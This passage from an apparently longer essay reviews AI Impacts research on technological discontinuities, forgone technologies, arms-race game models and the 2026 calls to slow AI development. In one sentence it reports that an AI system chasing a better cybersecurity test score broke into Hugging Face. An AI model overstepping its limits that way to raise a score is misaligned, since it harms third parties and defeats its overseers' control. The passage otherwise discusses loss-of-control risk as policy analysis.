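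## Histories of single breakthroughs and comparisons with nature

A curve can show that a technology jumped, but finding out why usually requires reading about how the technology came about. Rick Korzekwa did a lot of this reading while working on the historical trends, and he noticed four recurring patterns. He described them in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) as impressions he hadn't checked rigorously.

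### Four patterns around major advances

Korzekwa considered advances that brought an important new ability or clearly changed how people solve a problem, such as flight, the telegraph and the transistor. He left out many record-breaking ships and buildings, which he thought existed mainly because someone had the means and desire to build them. He also left out inventions that only scientists had found useful. Most of his cases had started as candidates for jumps, so they share the bias of the 38 trends, and they favor technologies whose progress is easy to measure.

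The laser fits all four patterns. One is that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. Theodore Maiman's 1960 laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Korzekwa's explanation is that whoever wants to be first drops every requirement that isn't essential. Maiman's rivals were working on designs that had clearer practical uses but were harder to get right.

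Progress tends to speed up after a breakthrough. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented. Korzekwa suggests that a crude first version leaves room for many easy improvements, and that people learn quickly once they have something to work on. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since it improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

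The third pattern is that a famous advance usually follows less famous ones. Scientists developed the argon flash, a light source driven by explosives, in the early 1940s, before the laser. Korzekwa's ten-year doubling time already includes it. By Grace's figures, intensity had been growing by only about half a percent a year before the flash, doubling about every 140 years. Korzekwa found this pattern the least striking of the four. Technology was generally accelerating from about 1700 to 1950, so almost any advance in that period would follow unusually fast progress, and he thought this could plausibly explain the whole pattern.

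Experts tend to disagree about which approach will work until one succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Similar doubts delayed penicillin by about ten years, and its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Researchers agreed that the mold made a substance that stopped bacteria from growing, and they disagreed mostly about details such as how stable the drug was. But all of Korzekwa's cases are successes. Experts presumably also disagreed about many ideas that failed, so disagreement alone is a poor sign that a breakthrough is near.

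Korzekwa estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. If the patterns were independent and equally likely to hold, each would have about an 84% chance of holding. He expected to deal with counterexamples by narrowing the class of advances that the patterns cover. This could make the patterns more accurate, but it would also be harder to know whether they apply to AI.

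The first two patterns also depend on what counts as the first version. A commenter on his post gave the example of the steam engine. The steam-powered devices of antiquity were useless, and many centuries of very slow progress followed. But if Thomas Newcomen's engine counts as the first version, it was already a commercial success, though only for pumping water out of coal mines.

### The atomic bomb

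Korzekwa's clearest exception to the first pattern is the atomic bomb, which was usable as a weapon from the start. The bomb's history also helps distinguish between the possible causes of its huge jump in explosive power.

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. A piece of uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction only above a certain size, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece before splitting another nucleus. Natural uranium is unsuitable for a bomb because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that splits easily.

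According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the physicist Otto Frisch asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls around February 1940 what would happen if someone had a large sample of pure uranium-235. They estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times as much, and the low estimate may have helped persuade others to consider the idea of an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that earlier arguments had "seemed to exclude this possibility".

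A British committee built on their work. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee's draft report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, in July 1941, days after a National Academy of Sciences report had disappointed him. The first atomic bomb exploded four years later.

Critical mass probably didn't cause much of the jump in explosive power. It sets a minimum size that rules out weak nuclear weapons, which might otherwise have filled the gap between chemical explosives and powerful bombs. But nobody knew that concentrating the uranium mattered until after 1938. Grace points out that if nuclear weapons had instead grown stronger gradually over the next seven years, explosives would still have gained about a thousand years of progress every year. She attributes the jump to the much greater energy of nuclear reactions and sees no obvious equivalent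 in AI.

She also warns against confusing this history with another nuclear analogy, which compares an intelligence explosion to a chain reaction. That analogy is about what happens inside a single pile of uranium, so how abruptly nuclear weapons arrived is not evidence for it.

Late understanding and heavy spending probably affected the date of the first nuclear bomb more than the size of the jump in explosive energy. With a smaller budget, the bomb might have come years later, but it would still have released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

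The scarcity of nuclear material led to a long argument in the comments on Korzekwa's post. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget went on building factories and producing the material. Korzekwa thought this scarcity, along with the need for speed and secrecy, had pushed the scientists to solve many practical problems before testing anything. Otherwise they would probably have first built a crude device that was useless as a weapon.

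A commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that obtaining the material was the hardest part of the project and that critical mass prevents anyone from practicing on a much weaker bomb. Korzekwa replied that the crude device would have been larger and heavier, but not necessarily much weaker. The simplest design fires one piece of nuclear material into another, like a gun. The scientists calculated that a plutonium bomb of this type would be too long to fit in an aircraft, which is partly why they turned to a more complicated design.

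The commenter answered that the uranium bomb Little Boy was this kind of crude gun, and it still far surpassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point, but said that the bomb contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was a strong reason to get it right the first time. He argued that the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as great, but the first laser was of little use because trying again was cheap.

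The two explanations are compatible. Physics explains why any working bomb would release so much energy, and scarcity helps explain why a plane could carry the first ones.

Whether the bomb is an exception depends on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests cost, including development, about $111,000 (in 2014 dollars) per ton of TNT they could replace, more than ten times the price of TNT. For an American plan from 2013, the figure is very roughly $400 a ton. Measured by energy per dollar, the first atomic bombs were terrible and later ones improved enormously, which fits Korzekwa's first two patterns.

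### Engineered flight and animal flight

AI Impacts also looked for precedents in nature. Evolution produced human intelligence and engineers are trying to match it, so comparing evolved and engineered solutions to other problems may help predict how soon and how well engineers will succeed. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists 32 candidate problems, including swimming, pumping blood and detecting sound. The team planned to find out how long engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match it, then to double it, and what progress looks like around the point where they match it. The page has no results yet, but the team finished a comparison of flight.

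AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines on two measures:

- distance per unit of energy = meters flown / kilojoules used
- mass moved per unit of energy = kilograms × meters flown / joules used

The table shows both animals and six of the machines. The ranges run from the most pessimistic inputs to the most optimistic.

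| Flyer | Mass moved (kg·m/J) | Distance (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| Gossamer Albatross, powered by pedaling | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Vickers Vimy, a First World War bomber | 0.081–0.25 | 0.025–0.05 |
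| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model airplane | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

In *Flights of wonder*, Grace compared the energy efficiency of flying animals and machines and wrote that "evolution mostly won." With help from the wind, a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometers on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. It flies 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, mostly because it weighs about half a gram. On a fairer measure that includes mass, the albatross beats the best machine, the 747, by a factor of about two to eight, and the 747 beats the butterfly.

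The averages of these estimates give a rough idea of how quickly engineers caught up, although the project didn't calculate this itself. The Wright Flyer of 1903 was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross. The type of bomber that first crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919 was about 13 times less efficient, and the 747-400, from the late 1980s, less than four times. So planes were useful long before they came close to the most efficient animal. The team chose its examples informally and included several of the planes "for reasons that are now obscure", so these figures aren't efficiency records.

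AI Impacts' later *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) seems to reverse the result, but it overstates the efficiency of this unmanned solar plane. It gives the plane 111.7 kg·m/J, about 37 times the albatross's best figure, by dividing the distance of a 26-day flight by the energy in one battery charge, even though the sun recharged the batteries along the way. A plane that stayed up twice as long would look twice as efficient. Allowing one full charge a day lowers the figure to about 4.3, and counting the solar power that the motors used directly would lower it further, so the plane and the bird may be about equal.

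AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020) counts only the energy that the bird itself uses, not the energy it gets from the wind. It assumes an average ground speed of 12 meters per second, which also depends on the wind.

The team also wanted to include very small drones but couldn't find data. ScienceBlog describes an experiment by David Lentink and his colleagues that partly fills this gap. They spun hummingbird wings like helicopter blades and compared them with the blades of a military helicopter about the size of a hummingbird. The blades were as efficient as the wings of average hummingbirds, but the best wings were about 27% more efficient. Efficiency is only one part of flying well, and Harvey, de Croon and colleagues observe in *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* that aircraft designers still can't reproduce many key characteristics of animal flight.

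AI Impacts called its comparison weak evidence about the best that evolution or engineers could do, because it covers few examples and neither the animals nor the machines were built purely for efficiency. It also noted that all the entries, from a butterfly to a jumbo jet, fall within a factor of about 100 of each other on the measure that includes mass. This may mean that physics makes much better performance hard to reach.

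### From wings to brains

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses these figures against a common argument that human-level AI must be far away because evolution took a very long time to produce some important property of the brain, such as learning from few examples, and engineers don't know how to reproduce it.

The essay argues that evolution would produce an intricate, efficient brain even if a simple, wasteful design could do the same work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth much harder, so evolution would favor a smaller, more efficient one. Engineers can often use more power instead. Planes fly without flapping their wings or matching a bird's energy efficiency. Anyone who thinks AI will be delayed because it lacks some property of the brain therefore has to show that AI needs that property and that engineers won't find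 it soon.

The essay also uses the history of flight to forecast AI. Its author guessed that airplanes arrived at about the time engines could produce as much power for their weight as bird muscle, and then had an assistant collect data on engines, which fit the guess. The equivalent milestone for AI would be enough computing power to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. The author considered this weak evidence and wanted to know whether flight was typical of cases where people copy something from nature.

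The analogy holds well on one point, that a machine can be useful while much less efficient than its natural counterpart. The best recent AI models are already useful, although they learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But an AI system that used a billion times as much energy as a brain would probably not be worth running.

The analogy is weaker as a way to predict dates. Physics explains why an airplane needs a light, powerful engine, but we don't understand equally well why a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime should be the threshold for human-level AI. The author also knew when airplanes had arrived before choosing engine power as the measure. Flight efficiency is a single quantity, whereas intelligence covers many abilities, and AI has matched people at some of them decades before others. We can also infer little from the limits on flight efficiency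 about how far AI could surpass the brain.

### What one case can establish

The single case of the atomic bomb shows that the first version of a technology can be immediately decisive. Korzekwa thought the same could happen with AI under the right conditions, such as a multibillion-dollar government effort. If AI follows the patterns he described more closely, important new abilities will first appear in systems that work poorly but then improve very quickly, and experts will argue about whether those abilities are feasible until someone demonstrates them.

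A case history can also identify the mechanism behind an advance, and the mechanism may be more useful for forecasting than the trend. The trend in chemical explosives could not have shown how powerful nuclear weapons would be, but the commenter who argued with Korzekwa about the bomb pointed out that measurements of atomic masses in the early twentieth century could have given a rough estimate.

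But case histories can't show how often a mechanism operates. The same commenter complained that anyone free to choose the technology, the period and the measure can find whatever pattern they like. Another suggested that AI might develop gradually, like computers and mobile phones, or mostly by scaling up existing designs, like big ships. Korzekwa accepted that there may never be a clear first version of an AI that changes the world.

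To find out how often first versions are useless, a researcher would need to choose technologies without knowing how they turned out and decide in advance what counts as a first version. The 50 technologies that Nuño Sempere took from Wikipedia would be a reasonable start, although all of them were successful enough to be listed.

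## Technologies that were valuable but not pursued

AI Impacts has also looked for forgone technologies, which seemed feasible and valuable to someone but which people banned, delayed or chose not to develop. If there are many of them, there is less reason to assume that someone will build dangerous AI just because it would be profitable.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued against the belief that technology follows a fixed path and that holding any of it back is therefore futile and extreme. She noticed that people who feared extinction from AI would work for fifteen years on designing a safe superhuman machine, but dismissed slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious. She thought they should judge the two plans by the same standard.

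Grace first argues that people pursue very few of the technologies they could. Most would be worthless, so nobody has to hold them back. She puts AI that would probably kill its makers in the same category, because there is no economic incentive to build a machine that harms whoever switches it on. This argument holds only if the makers recognize the danger. Grace accepts that they might not, or that they might care more about a chance of scientific success than about later harm.

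She therefore also lists technologies that look valuable but that people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and new recreational drugs. Another is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

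Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. About ten years passed before anyone made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic pressure on them is weaker than many assume.

### Different ways of holding back

Her examples work in quite different ways.

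| Form | How it works | Example | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law forbids the technology | Nuclear power in Italy | Since the late 1980s |
| Moratorium | Researchers agree to pause | Some experiments with recombinant DNA | 1974–1975 |
| Heavy regulation | The technology is legal but too expensive | New reactors in the United States | Since the late 1970s |
| Stigma | People avoid it to protect their reputations | Scientific papers on geoengineering | Until 2006 |
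| Neglect | Nobody takes it up | Penicillin as a drug | 1928–1939 |

Cases of neglect suggest that need and potential profit aren't always enough to get a good idea developed quickly. They are poor evidence that people can deliberately hold back a technology, since nobody decided to delay penicillin.

Several of these forms of coordination don't require countries to sign anything. Grace points out that almost nobody wears Victorian clothes, because it would be weird, and almost nobody eats sand, because nobody wants to. She thinks that if AI is dangerous enough, spreading good information might be most of the coordination required.

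AI Impacts then started a project on what it calls resisted technological temptations, cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mostly on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that the team had not investigated.

### Nuclear power

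Only some countries have forgone nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government committed to it without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear power came to supply 70% of France's electricity. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) contrasts France with the United States, Germany and Italy.

In the United States, local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964, but the anti-nuclear movement never won a national vote against nuclear power. Instead, the federal regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Builders have completed only two reactors begun since 1978. Heninger was unsure whether activists had deliberately used regulation to achieve this,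 or whether the regulator had no incentive to get plants built.

He estimated what the country gives up by supposing that a fifth of its electricity switched from coal to nuclear, and that better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal:

20% × 4 billion megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

The switch would also avoid about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and $30 billion a year in climate damage. These figures are somewhat generous. Coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity by 2022, so the calculation assumes nuclear power would replace all of it. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money directly, and would avoid about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion in climate damage.

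Germany's government decided to close its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last one shut in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year.

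Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. It planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, shortly after Fukushima.

Opposition has been easier to reverse elsewhere. Japan shut down every reactor after Fukushima and later restarted some. In *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, the AI Now Institute attributes the industry's current revival almost entirely to AI's demand for electricity. The institute opposes the revival and says its supporters are using a supposed race with China to justify abandoning old safety limits. If the institute is right, demand from a wealthy new industry and talk of a race with a rival country can weaken restraint that has lasted for decades.

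### Geoengineering

The most discussed form of geoengineering is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

No single decision-maker would receive anything like that benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain roughly $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build levees for the same price or less, and an oil company would gain little and might provoke a backlash. The temptation for any one of them was therefore perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the full benefit.

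At first, scientists themselves held back geoengineering research. AI Impacts dates the proposal to 1974, but publishing on the subject was taboo until 2006, when the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen wrote about it. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009, and Crutzen's influence seems to explain much of the change.

Researchers attempted two outdoor geoengineering experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups persuaded advisory committees and governments to refuse permission. Heninger thinks large countries hold back mainly because nobody has measured the risks outdoors. Opponents can cite this lack of evidence, which their opposition to experiments helps to maintain.

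Heninger also describes the risks as much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. This is hard to know without the missing experiments, and his own list of risks includes shifts in rainfall and "unknown unknowns". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers current systems of governance unfit to keep human, technological and ecological systems secure together. Project Syndicate's *Let's Talk About Geoengineering* includes arguments that avoiding research now could make later misuse more likely, as well as arguments that the whole idea distracts from real solutions to climate change.

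### Vaccine challenge trials

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for enough people to catch the disease. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) wrote that such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate of one to eight months, which would have saved between 720,000 and 5.8 million years of life. AI Impacts estimates that the world lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives by not pursuing these trials.

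Public anger at early trials led to strict ethical standards, which American review boards have enforced since 1974. Korzekwa thinks it matters a great deal that people blame boards for approving harmful trials but hardly ever for preventing useful ones. But it is unclear how much the drug companies were tempted. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines two months earlier, because demand wasn't changing that quickly.

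Challenge trials are restricted, but researchers never gave them up completely. They ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and British researchers infected volunteers with Covid-19 after several vaccines had been approved. According to Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the early findings helped guide British policy on how long people should isolate. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 new challenge studies now begin each year, which is only 2% of infectious-disease trials, but the number is rising. Even so, a delay of a few months in 2020 was enough to cause harm.

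### Asilomar and other fears of catastrophe

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by Harlan Stewart, describes a case in which biologists restrained themselves. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but dropped the plan after other scientists persuaded him that the bacteria might escape from the laboratory.

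In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked for a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Biologists observed the moratorium even though they disagreed about the danger. The next year, scientists, lawyers and policy-makers met at Asilomar, California. They decided that most of the research could resume under strict guidelines, but that experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes should not go ahead. The National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding and gradually relaxed many of them. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible when they had no data.

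Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop voluntarily while a risk is unclear. It was also a fairly easy case, because the pause was short, covered only some experiments, and came before companies had built an industry on the technique.

Stewart found four other fields in which scientists considered whether their work could end the world.

| Work | Fear | Highest acceptable risk that someone proposed | Outcome |
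|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–1945 | Setting fire to the atmosphere | 3 in a million | Went ahead |
| Heavy-ion collider, 1999 | Creating matter that destroys the Earth | 2 in 100 million | Went ahead |
| Messages to extraterrestrials, since about 2005 | Attracting hostile aliens | None found | Unresolved |
| Advanced AI | Losing control of it | 2 in 100 | No moratorium |

The figure for the bomb comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's memory of a conversation with the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, insisted that ignition was impossible. The physicist Adrian Kent considered the collider figure far too lax, because it amounted to 120 expected deaths and nobody would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion a year.

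The AI figure is from computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who might accept a 2% risk if humanity got answers to its greatest questions in return. Stewart calculates that a 2% risk equals about 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's figure is lower than the 5–10% chance of extinction or similar that the median researcher gave in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

Physicists could calculate the risks of the bomb and the collider. In the three fields where nobody could calculate the risks, some scientists asked for a moratorium, but only the biologists got one.

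### How well the cases apply to AI

Before Grace wrote her essay, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, though many needed much more study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them, that Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, and that English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas's work is separate from AI Impacts', but it isn't a fully independent check on Grace's list, because she drew on his spreadsheet to make it.

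Maas and AI Impacts both searched for cases where people held back, so their collections have the same selection problem as the search for jumps. They can disprove the claim that people always build what is valuable, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds, because they leave out technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Maas thinks memory creates a bias the other way, though nobody has measured which bias is larger. In Maas's account, people remember terrible weapons and broken treaties but largely forget abandoned projects, and later observers assume those projects would never have worked.

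Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features weak or absent in AI.

Korzekwa's main doubt about the three detailed cases was that he couldn't tell whether the temptation in them was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because so much of the value would have gone to the public. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, which is another reason AI is probably a stronger temptation than anything Heninger studied.

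AI is also easier to hide and to copy than nuclear power. An inspector can recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data center training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) points out that nobody can then monitor or recall the model. Korzekwa adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

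Most of the examples are also delays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Grace's examples don't refute this, since any of these technologies could still arrive. But she thinks even a delay is valuable. A single year gives safety researchers more time, and international politics and public opinion can change quickly, as opinion did in February 2020. She also suspects that regulation and public distaste often delay technologies by much more than a year or two, and the examples of nuclear power and geoengineering support her view.

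AI Impacts' own researchers think much of this restraint did harm. Korzekwa calls public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken". Grace is somewhat encouraged by such clumsy regulation, because it means that regulators can slow a field without understanding it. She expects badly aimed rules to slow AI on balance. But they could also block useful products while dangerous research continues, and Korzekwa thinks developers might make a lot of progress toward dangerous systems without deploying much.

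Grace takes seriously the argument that fast progress now would be safer, for example because it would make later progress smoother. She is unsure whether it is right, and she tentatively supports slowing down.

### Whether racing is in the racers' interest

The most common objection is that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace answers with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit. If only one player builds, that player also takes ten units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

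Grace then assumes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. The table shows one player's average result.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the rival does, so both would hold back if they trusted each other and build if they didn't.

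Grace did not publish the following calculation, but it shows how much the result depends on the odds of destruction. If p is the chance of destruction, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20p on average, so building alone is worthwhile whenever p is below 45%. At a risk of 10%, the game is still an ordinary arms race. But under these payoffs, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only when p is below about 8%.

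In this game, a second builder adds no danger, so a player whose rival is already building does better by building too unless p is above 90%, however bad extinction is. In reality, a second builder might leave everyone less time to work on safety.

Grace accounts for this in a more detailed model, where players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety but gets half the benefit of the player's safety work. The player should still put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more. If none of the safety work reached the rival, doing this would achieve nothing. Grace says the models "probably aren't very good" and uses them only to argue that the case for racing is far from obvious.

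Grace (2023) made the point more simply in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, arguing that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI arms race may be the AI itself.

She also observes that countries often become cautious about the same things without a treaty. Genetically modifying people might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, and a scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison.

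### The calls to slow down in 2026

Grace complained in 2022 that people worried about AI barely discussed slowing it down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that its capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A day after publication, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved an early copy of the list, in which nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

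The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They said that competition keeps any one company or country from doing so alone. This resembles Grace's game, where players would rather hold back together but are afraid to go first. The statement is evidence that many of those in the race doubt that racing is good for them, although signing a statement is much easier than stopping work.

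The pressure had grown after an AI system trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced his company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a leading developer can stop for a while, at least after a shock. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called such incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Heninger had found that warning shots turned governments against nuclear power, but the AI incidents have not yet led to anything as drastic as Germany's nuclear plant closures.

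On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Elon Musk replied that he was right, and Altman also supported slowing down. Anthropic committed to the first of the essay's three steps, which gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems. That access would help others check whether the company was keeping a promise to slow down, but it doesn't slow development itself. The biologists of 1974 had stopped their experiments before they met at Asilomar, whereas Anthropic released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

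Other executives disagreed with the goal. Axios reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were more afraid of a small group controlling AI than of AI spreading too fast.

Even discussing a joint slowdown carries a legal risk. On September 18, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The lawsuit gives cautious company lawyers a reason to avoid such talks, though it doesn't establish that the talks are illegal.

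President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep the American lead over China, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the executives of fearmongering. Amodei's essay had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that slowing down together is incompatible with beating China, and that many of the most important people in the debate want both. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than Cold War nuclear treaties were.

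The two governments have since moved a little closer. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and two countries can agree on guardrails without either slowing down.

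## Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

The rarity of jumps in other technologies would be a poor guide to AGI if something about AGI made a jump more likely. On a 2018 page, AI Impacts examined eleven arguments that something does. For each, it gave the argument, the counterarguments, a verdict and usually the findings that would change the verdict.

AI Impacts asked how likely a jump is because two of the futures that people worry about arguably require a large one. In the first, a single party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the second, a single deployment of an AI system is the event that matters. If a jump is unlikely, preparing for these futures is less important.

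The table sorts the arguments by the kind of reasoning behind them, which is not how AI Impacts arranged them.

| Kind | Argument | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Hominid variation | A small evolutionary change made humans vastly more successful than their relatives | Weak |
| Evolution | Brain scaling | Somewhat larger brains have much greater abilities | Weak |
| Simplicity | One algorithm | Intelligence depends on one simple discovery | Weak |
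| Copying | Deployment scaling | Once one AGI exists, copies are cheap | Rests on a confusion |
| Copying | Train vs. test | Anyone who can afford to develop an AGI can afford to run vast numbers of them | Weak, but a stronger version may exist |
| First versions | Starting high | AGI will start far above zero on new and important measures | Unlikely |
| First versions | Uneven skills | A system that is good enough at everything will be far better than people at some things | Countered |
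| Precedent | AlphaZero | A recent AI system was already a jump | Not investigated |
| Thresholds | Payoff thresholds | Steady technical progress can suddenly become valuable | Weak |
| Thresholds | Competition with humans | Being slightly better than people is worth far more than being slightly worse | Weak |
| Feedback | Intelligence explosion | AI that improves AI speeds up its own progress | Counterargument prevails for now |

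### Evolution and hardware

Humans separated from other hominids recently in evolutionary terms, yet they do some things incomparably better. If evolution got such large returns from a small change, AI researchers might too. AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans are now good at, such as physics, and that it is unclear whether humans were unusually far ahead at what evolution selected for. Breeding apes for human-style success could probably have produced animals with chimp-sized brains that did human things somewhat badly. Humans may also owe their success more to language, which lets a group share what its members learn, than to better individual brains.

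The brain-scaling argument holds that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in size, so AI might improve disproportionately with more hardware. AI Impacts replies that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, so a jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly.

Recent AI development provides a fairly direct test of this argument. Developers multiplied the computing power used in training by four or five every year from 2010 to 2024, and the gains were steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about the same amount each time computing power grows by the same factor, which works out at about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The best score has recently risen by 14 points a year.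 To gain ten years of progress at once, or 140 points, from hardware alone would therefore take a little over nine tenfold increases, or roughly two billion times as much computing power.

An index can rise steadily even if the ability it measures improves unevenly. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Ten points near the top of the index could therefore be a much bigger improvement than ten points near the bottom.

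AI Impacts would take the evolutionary arguments more seriously if individual humans were radically better than apes at something evolution was selecting for, or if individual ability explained most of human success. Both questions are about humans, so the steady returns to hardware in AI don't answer them.

### A single discovery

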